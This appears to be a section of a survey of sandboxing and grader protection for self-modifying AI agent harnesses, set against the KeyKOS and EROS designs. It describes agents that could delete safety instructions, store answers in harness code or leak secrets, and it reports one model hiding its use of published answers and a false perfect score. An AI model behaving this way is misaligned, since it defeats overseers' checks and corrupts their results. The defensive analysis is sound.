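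The isolated sandboxes limited the agent's authority, as did a network connection that, during editing, reached only a few sites such as package registries. The fixed interface limited it little, because a call that runs any shell command can do whatever the environment permits. The interface was important because it kept one trustworthy record of each run and gave every version of the agent the same entry point.

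Xu also illustrates why instructions in an editable harness are a poor safeguard. The original system prompt told the agent never to cheat, but the agent could delete that line. It couldn't remove a similar requirement that was added to the end of every task from outside the harness. Xu warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its harness, and recommends keeping safeguards elsewhere and reviewing the evolved code before using it.

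*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the archive method of the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent editing its own code can compare its runs on several tasks, or study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled a task that it failed. On 60 Polyglot tasks, this raised the success rate from 50.8% to 93.2% without changing the model. An earlier method that used one failed run at a time reached 77.9% with the same number of evaluations.

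All of this took place in isolated containers with no network connection and read-only access to the host's files. If those files included a secret, an agent could still read it and copy it into its own code, and the secret would leave the container when someone used that version elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or hostile edit can persist in later generations, and ask for a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent writable storage or outside services. A planted instruction could presumably also spread when an agent reads another branch's runs. The researchers did not audit the evolved agents for safety, so it is unknown whether anything harmful spread this way.

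*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent that edits the harness from the agent that uses it. Nine models each tried to improve a small harness for a different, fixed model. Each editing model could read the results and expected answers of 160 practice tasks but write only to the harness and a scratch folder. For each test, the system made a read-only snapshot of the harness and ran it in a new workspace without the answers. The best result raised the score on 448 separate tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 that harnesses built by engineers achieved.

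The harness could still carry information between the two agents, because one writes it and the other runs it. An editing model could store the practice answers in the harness code. These answers would not help the final score, which comes from separate tasks, and Huang and colleagues also scan the code. A read-only snapshot does not protect against answers already stored in the harness, because it only prevents later changes.

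| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed | How access can grow during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | Skills, tools, memory, child agents and saved versions | The admission checks, the task ceiling and the list of destinations | The host grants it |
| OpenShell | Tools, skills and code inside the sandbox | The supervisor and the stored credentials | A person approves a new policy |
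| Xu's system | All harness code and the notes | The execution interface, the acceptance checks and the graders | No step for this |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's own source code | The containers and the programs that test and select versions | No step for this |
| Evo-Bench | The harness for the tasks and a scratch folder | The editing model's own harness, the scorers and the budgets | No step for this |

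### Keeping graders and logs out of reach

In the research systems, the grader needs the same protection as the sandbox. Shah and Kathrotia express this by describing harness improvement as a search for the harness *h* with the highest expected score, E[*R*(τ)], subject to

E[cost(τ)] ≤ *B* and *G*(*h*, *h*₀) = 1.

Here τ is the record of a run, and *R*, a grader outside the harness, scores it 0 or 1. *B* is a limit on the tokens used per task. *G* is a test that accepts *h* only if its new code actually runs and its scores on validation tasks are no worse than those of the starting harness *h*₀. The agent may choose *h*, but it must not be able to change *R*, *B* or *G*. Otherwise it could satisfy the formula without getting better at anything.

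The research systems protect the grader in different ways. Xu adds the reference answers and grading tests to the task's environment only after the agent has finished. Evo-Bench keeps its scorers, task list and attempt count on the host, and runs the final tasks only once the harness can no longer change. Isolation alone didn't prevent every problem in Evo-Bench, because web-search tasks need a connection that can also lead to published answers. Huang and colleagues audited the full records, found that one of the nine models had tried to hide its use of such material, and set the affected scores to zero.

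That audit was possible because the agents couldn't edit the records. In Xu's system, the fixed interface records each run, and the agent can write its own separate log for later sessions to read. The agent's log may help it improve, but only the interface's record is good evidence of what it did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's false perfect score came from ignoring this difference.

Agent libOS adds the rule that a record must never grant access. A log entry showing that the developer approved an upload last week doesn't permit one today. Otherwise an agent that could influence its logs could also influence its permissions.

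### Comparison with the factory and the constructor

The KeyKOS factory and the EROS constructor already separated a program's code from its authority by inspecting its capabilities without reading its code. This approach suits a self-modifying agent well, because a launcher could run the same check on every new version of the harness and automatically accept any that needed only connections the developer had already accepted. Someone would have to review a version only if it needed additional connections.

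None of the 2026 systems works quite like this. A factory is sealed, so a changed program needs a new factory and a new inspection. Agent libOS instead lets an agent change while it runs, and checks every request the agent makes. This approach is more flexible and can limit single operations, but the checks have to be right every time, not only at the start. OpenShell's prover is closer to the constructor, because it examines permissions before they take effect and can do so without reading the agent's code.

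Shapiro and Weber's proof also gives the older systems stronger support, although it covers only a model of EROS. Agent libOS has a precise rule and a set of tests but no such proof, and Zhang explicitly doesn't claim noninterference. The trusted computing base of Agent libOS includes the Python interpreter, the database, the host's operating system and every program that carries out requests, which is much more than the roughly 50,000 lines KeyKOS relied on. If the whole runtime ran inside a virtual machine, a mistake in it would expose only what that machine can reach.

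### What a fixed boundary costs

Holding part of a system fixed prevents the agent from improving that part. Xu criticises earlier systems because their editing agent runs on a harness that people designed and never benefits from the improvements it makes. Evo-Bench keeps that harness fixed on purpose, to compare models fairly. Holding a few parts fixed doesn't seem to have limited performance much so far. Xu's experiment held only the interface and the outer checks fixed, and its agent roughly matched a harness built by professional engineers.

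Fixed parts also restrict ordinary work. Agent libOS has no Git operation for cloning a repository or updating a submodule, so an agent that needs either for a repair would have to wait for the operator or use a shell, which restores much of the authority the design was meant to remove. Its supervised mode for long tasks continues automatically after an agent loads a skill, if that was the agent's only action in that step. If the agent changes its set of tools in another way, the task stops until a person looks at it. This precaution is sensible, but it reduces some of the autonomy that made self-modification attractive.

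Approvals have a different cost. Let *P*₀ be the agent's permissions at the start and *D*ᵢ the permissions that approval number *i* adds. After *n* approvals, the agent has

*P*ₙ = *P*₀ ∪ *D*₁ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ,

and the cautious bound on its authority is now *U*(*P*ₙ) instead of *U*(*P*₀). Each addition can be harmless while the total is not. The developer might let the agent read a private library on Monday and post to a public issue tracker on Thursday. Neither request looks alarming, but together they let the agent publish the library. Users who already approve most prompts are unlikely to remember Monday's decision on Thursday.

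A ceiling set in advance limits *P*ₙ however many requests the developer approves. In Agent libOS, someone has to write that ceiling. Otherwise, the runtime creates a record automatically, and the host's later grants can exceed it. It also helps to make permissions expire and to show the reviewer the whole resulting policy, not just the latest addition. NVIDIA's prover could do this if the operator's boundaries rule out the dangerous combination.

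Letting a model assess requests can also reduce the number of prompts. Agent libOS includes this as an option, switched off by default. Based on the model's findings, the system can refer a request to a person or withhold automatic approval, but the findings can't make up for a missing permission. At most, the system may issue a one-time capability for a read operation on a short low-risk list, and only if every other condition holds. This is a safer role for a fallible model than deciding which commands may leave the sandbox.

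An agent can do harm without exceeding its authority. Zhang acknowledges that a prompt injection may lead to a damaging action that the task's policy permits, or use up the agent's budget on requests that the runtime keeps refusing. A bad self-modification can also do harm, without any attacker. When GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote its harness in Xu's experiment, it added code that deleted old messages to save space, sometimes including the user's requests. This made runs longer. The model concluded that it was repeating useless attempts and cut the saved history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its average score ended 9.2 points below that of the original 49-line harness.

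All those versions passed the acceptance checks, which tested whether the harness ran, not whether it was better. The changes needed no new permission, so no sandbox would have stopped them. Comparing each version with the previous one on separate tasks probably would have stopped them, but Xu concedes that the method still lacks an affordable way to validate each update.
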